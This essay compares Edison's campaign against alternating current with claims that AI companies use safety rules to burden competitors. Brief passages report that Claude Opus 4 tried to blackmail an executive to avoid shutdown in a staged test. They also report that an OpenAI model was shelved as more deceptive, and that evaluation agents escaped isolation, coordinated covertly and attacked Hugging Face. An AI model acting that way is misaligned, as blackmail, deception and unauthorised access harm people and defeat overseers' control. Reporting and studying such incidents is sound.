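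Adam Allerhand, a retired chemist who has written a history of electric lighting, told Feifer that "people were not afraid of alternating current", and pointed out that they went on buying it. Feifer thinks New Yorkers feared high-voltage wires in the street and did not much care which current they carried. This fits the demand to bury the wires very well. The sales are weaker evidence of what householders thought, since the buyers were mostly lighting companies and towns, which cared about cost. *Edison to Enron* quotes a claim from an older biography of Elihu Thomson that Edison's propaganda left the public, and even insurance companies, unsure what was safe. Some people may well have stayed with gas. Nobody knows how fast AC would have spread without the campaign.

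Cole and Chandler attribute Edison's defeat to Westinghouse's response. Westinghouse ignored the attacks at first, then disputed them, and finally changed the subject to how far his system could grow, which the Chicago fair demonstrated to millions of visitors. Cole and Chandler argue that by then Westinghouse's improvements had made Edison's warnings irrelevant to most customers.

The economist Paul David (1992), in *Heroes, herds and hysteresis in technological history*, argues instead that Edison was buying time to leave the business. If so, the failure of the bills matters less, because a year or two of doubt about AC would have been enough to protect the value of his companies until he could get out. The dates fit this account, since Edison was already spending most of his time on other inventions in 1888 and left the business four years later. But he had been predicting since 1886 that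 Westinghouse would kill a customer, and he was still opposing AC inside his own firm when the firm would probably have been worth more with an alternating system to sell. That looks more like conviction, or stubbornness, than an exit plan. He could have had both motives, and Hastings, who organised much of the campaign, may have had different reasons from Edison's.

Direct current lasted for decades because cities had a great deal of money in DC networks and no reason to scrap them, so its survival should not be counted as a success for the campaign. Paserba and Cunningham (2024), in *DC Survival*, call it a legend that AC replaced DC at once. The rotary converter, which turns one kind of current into the other, let a company supply an old DC district from a distant AC station. David and Bunn, in *The economics of gateway technologies and network evolution*, trace its part in the spread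 of AC between 1890 and 1910. By 1931 alternating current had 98 percent of the American market, though New York's last DC service did not shut down until 2007.

### Topsy

The best-known story about the campaign, which concerns an elephant named Topsy, is false. The owners of Luna Park, an amusement park under construction on Coney Island, killed her on 4 January 1903. In May 1902 she had killed a man who was teasing her, and after more trouble at Coney Island, much of it the fault of a drunken handler, the owners decided to get rid of her. They planned to hang her, but the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals objected, and the owners and the Society agreed on poison, strangulation and electricity.

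The Edison Electric Illuminating Company of Brooklyn supplied the power, and its electricians sent 6,600 volts through Topsy for ten seconds. The company got its name from an old licence to use Edison's system, and he had no part in running it. A crew from the Edison Manufacturing Company filmed the killing. Edison was president of that firm, but a manager, William Gilmore, ran it day to day. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Did Edison really electrocute Topsy the Elephant?* reports that no newspaper account mentions Edison and none of his surviving letters from the period mentions the elephant. His correspondence with Gilmore that January and February was mainly about patents for phonograph speakers.

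Edison also had nothing to gain from Topsy's death. The contest with Westinghouse had been over for a decade, he had left the lighting business, and General Electric machines supplied the alternating current that killed her. A film meant to frighten people away from AC would have been an attack on the company that had absorbed his own. The one real connection is that the society's officers thought electricity humane partly because of the animal experiments at Edison's laboratory in the 1880s.

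The title of the 74-second film, *Electrocuting an Elephant*, usually appears beside Edison's name. The film was largely forgotten until a 1979 comedy and a 1991 documentary about Coney Island used parts of it. *Wired* later ran the headline "Edison Fries an Elephant to Prove His Point", and Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry* lists Topsy's death among the public electrocutions Edison organised. The legend is easy to believe because Edison did help Brown with real experiments meant to make the same point.

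### Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies*

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, made electricity one of nine historical cases in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), in a chapter called "Charged Arguments". Feifer drew on the book for much of his research. According to the Belfer Center's summary, Juma argues that people usually debate a new technology in terms of its risks to health, safety or morals, and that unacknowledged economic interests often lie behind "these legitimate concerns".

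Edison's article fits this closely. He wrote at length about danger and his competitors' savings on copper, but hardly mentioned what a voltage cap would do for his own sales. But Juma's word "legitimate" also matters, because exposing a commercial motive does not show that the concern is unfounded. Juma also holds that resistance to new technology is not always futile.

He adds that controversy grows sharper when people think a few will enjoy a technology's benefits while many bear its risks. New York in the late 1880s was such a place, since electric light at home was a luxury and the wires killed linemen, a clerk and a fruit dealer. When a wire killed a fifteen-year-old peddler in 1888, the *Tribune* wrote that it was almost a pity the victim had not been a millionaire, because then the city might have put the wires underground. The city began to cut them down only a year and a half later,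 after Feeks's death.

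## The charge that AI companies use safety to burden competitors, 2023 to 2026

A 300-volt limit would have forced Westinghouse to spend much more on copper and cost Edison nothing. Economists now call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors close, and may never earn the money back. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable at once, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor sells less and prices rise. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which can shut competitors out while being "virtually costless" to the firm that wanted it.

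### When the strategy pays

The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm sells to whatever demand the fringe leaves over. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, the price it can charge goes up by more than its own average cost. When a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by ΔMC, the price goes up by

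ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s)f))

where e measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, f how strongly the fringe's output responds to price, and s is the dominant firm's share of the market. The strategy therefore works best when buyers have nowhere else to go and the fringe is big enough for its lost output to matter.

A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit, but it can drive small firms out of business or discourage them from starting. In an invented example, a large AI company sells 1 billion units of service a year and a small one sells 2 million, both at $10 a unit. A safety law costs each company $5 million a year, which adds half a cent to the large company's average cost per unit and $2.50 to the small one's. If the small company was making a profit of $2 a unit, it now loses money and closes. Supply falls by about 0.2 percent,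 and if demand falls by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the price rises by 2 cents. The large company spends $5 million a year on compliance and takes in an extra $20 million.

But if the law exempts the small company, or if customers can switch to a foreign supplier the law does not cover, the price stays at $10 and the large company is $5 million poorer.

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also published in 1983, explained how such laws gain support. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they want their legal competitors closed. Yandle thought these alliances were most successful when they addressed a real public concern, which is close to what Juma found in the Edison case. The bootleggers' profits don't affect whether the Baptists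 are right about alcohol.

### Licences and "regulatory capture", 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation gave them a cartel protected from start-ups and open source. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture of the AI industry". Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are bent to serve the firms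 they are meant to control. The same month Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

All three were defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A licence that only a rich company could obtain would fit Salop and Scheffman's theory well. But Altman had asked for a threshold that would exempt small developers, so whether the charge held depended on where Congress set the threshold, and Congress did not pass a licensing law.

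In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei said in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone could check the exemption in the statute, and it was a good answer to Sacks's claim about start-ups.

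Critics also said that Anthropic staged its alarming results. In a test published in June 2025, the company gave models access to a fictional firm's emails, which showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and leading models from other companies did so nearly as often. The researchers acknowledged that they had arranged the scenario to leave the model few other options. Like a crash test, the staged scenario could show that a model was capable of blackmail but not how often one would try it in ordinary use. That November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, LeCun told a worried senator that people were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

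### The exchanges of 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Amodei noted that critics had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks told the labs to go ahead, since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

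This was a fair reply, because nobody was stopping Anthropic from slowing down. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and in November Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that everyone complied. Such a law would appeal both to a company sincerely worried about a race and to one that wanted to hold its competitors back.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks found some of its ideas reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

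Safety advocates disliked the draft for the opposite reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how hard it would have been to block a model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have had to weigh the harm to the developer of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group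 LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. If he was right, the company was looking after itself, but mostly by limiting what the government could do to it, whereas Sacks had accused it of wanting heavy rules for everyone else. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei later said he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task.

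On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, and a slower overall pace at the frontier. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes later passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more legal risk than its leaked draft had.

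Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a reply quoted in the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) made the same charge, suggesting that the companies might just want to cement their position and block newcomers. Whether Sacks was right about the costs depends on which companies a law would cover.

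### Who would pay

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model of that size and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

Reaching SB 53's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, because a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would need about 70 million hours. A company that can spend that much on computing can afford to write a report. SB 53 therefore looks like the version of the invented example in which the small firm is exempt, and it is a poor tool for hurting start-ups.

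The draft Anthropic circulated set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which on the same assumptions cost about $14 million. An audit costing a few million dollars would be a serious expense for a company with that budget. The same training run gets cheaper as chips improve, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually". But *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a bill with two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, under which the biggest labs would have to publish safety plans and pay for outside evaluations, so Sacks's warning fits the computing threshold better than it fits the bill as a whole.

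He also argued that 10²⁵ was far too low to count as the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times higher. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on that figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, California's threshold misses many of Anthropic's own models. A lower threshold would bring more of them under the law, along with more small developers, so there is a safety reason for choosing 10²⁵ as well as a possible commercial one. Kaplan's figures also suggest that computing power is becoming a poor measure of which models are dangerous.

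Congress is considering three main AI bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its original version varied the duties with the size of the developer, and a sponsor said it was meant for only a "handful of companies". The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people.

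The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023, because it would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It would most support Andreessen's complaint if approval were slow and expensive and the threshold were low. But the companies releasing the most advanced models would have to apply first and most often.

Any power to block a model would pose a particular problem for open-weight developers. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a regulator worried about one has to act before its release, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off when a court orders it to. Open-weight developers would also find liability harder to manage because they no longer control how people use their models. These burdens are real, and they arise from the same feature that worries safety advocates. VandeHei and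 Allen note that advocates have long warned about models that users can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and American law may not reach all of them. If customers switched to those models, American labs would pay for compliance without getting the higher prices that make the strategy worthwhile.

### Evidence about motive

The best evidence against a purely commercial motive is that the companies have set back their own work without adding to their competitors' expenses. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, shortly before its planned release, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Anthropic delayed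 the start of training on its next model by six weeks.

They may still have been good for business. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. OpenAI's delay was short, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

People with no AI product to protect have given stronger warnings than the companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told people who put safety first to leave the leading labs. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a piece for the AI Futures Project forecasting group, that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei opposes a pause. In September 2026, Consumer Reports,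 Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, not the companies. It is hard to see these critics, who plainly distrust the companies, as a front for Anthropic or OpenAI.

A serious incident has also occurred that nobody staged to alarm the public. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The finding embarrassed OpenAI, but METR's independence is disputed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites a critic who considers METR too small to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and too dependent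 on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Karpf adds that evaluators working inside a lab for much less pay than its staff would end up applying for jobs there.

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks every one of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slowdown. It also already does much of the testing and auditing that he wants the law to require, so it would have less to change than its competitors. Salop and Scheffman described this kind of standard, which costs the company supporting it almost nothing. But a company that adopted good practices first and then asked others to follow would have the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't show whether the safety concern or the business plan came first.

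The companies' lobbying is less flattering to them. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act even as Altman was calling for regulation around the world. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's present law. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen brought up the companies' power to set the agenda. Together with the leaked draft, this is fairly good evidence that AI companies use their influence in their own interest, but weaker evidence that they use it to get strict rules that crush their competitors.

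The evidence for Anthropic's claims about hacking is mixed too. In April 2026 the company restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. Anthropic had a real reason for caution, although some of the alarm about the model went beyond the evidence.

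### What the accusers stand to gain

Most of the people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have a financial reason to oppose strict AI laws. Sacks is a venture capitalist. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI among his investments, though he rejected the article's account. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million that campaigns against state AI laws it considers too strict. When LeCun made his accusation in 2023, he worked for Meta, which was then giving away the best-known American open-weight models. Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies.

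Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, also gave money to Leading the Future to prevent regulation, although OpenAI is one of the companies accused of wanting too much of it. In November 2026, on the same day Amodei published his principles, Brockman and Altman issued a memo asking for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

### Earlier comparisons with electricity

People were comparing AI with early electricity before Sacks and Amodei fell out. In 2022 two writers on AI governance spent about two weeks studying the history of electrical regulation for lessons. They warned that neither had a background in history, and one thought the result more likely than not to contain an important error. They took Edison's campaign as a warning to people who want AI regulated for safety, because accidents create public demand for rules and companies can use that demand to get rules that suit them.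 They also understated Edison's case by writing that neither type of current is inherently more dangerous, when alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at the same amperage.

In her *Fortune* column *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity*, Jones (2024) focused more on New Yorkers' fear of overhead wires than on the fight over the two currents. She quoted the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman, who called electricity probably the most regulated industry in American history and pointed out that it still innovates. She also wondered whether Altman might be today's Edison and Amodei today's Nikola Tesla, the inventor whose alternating-current motor Westinghouse licensed, though Amodei would be closer to Edison if Sacks is right about Anthropic.
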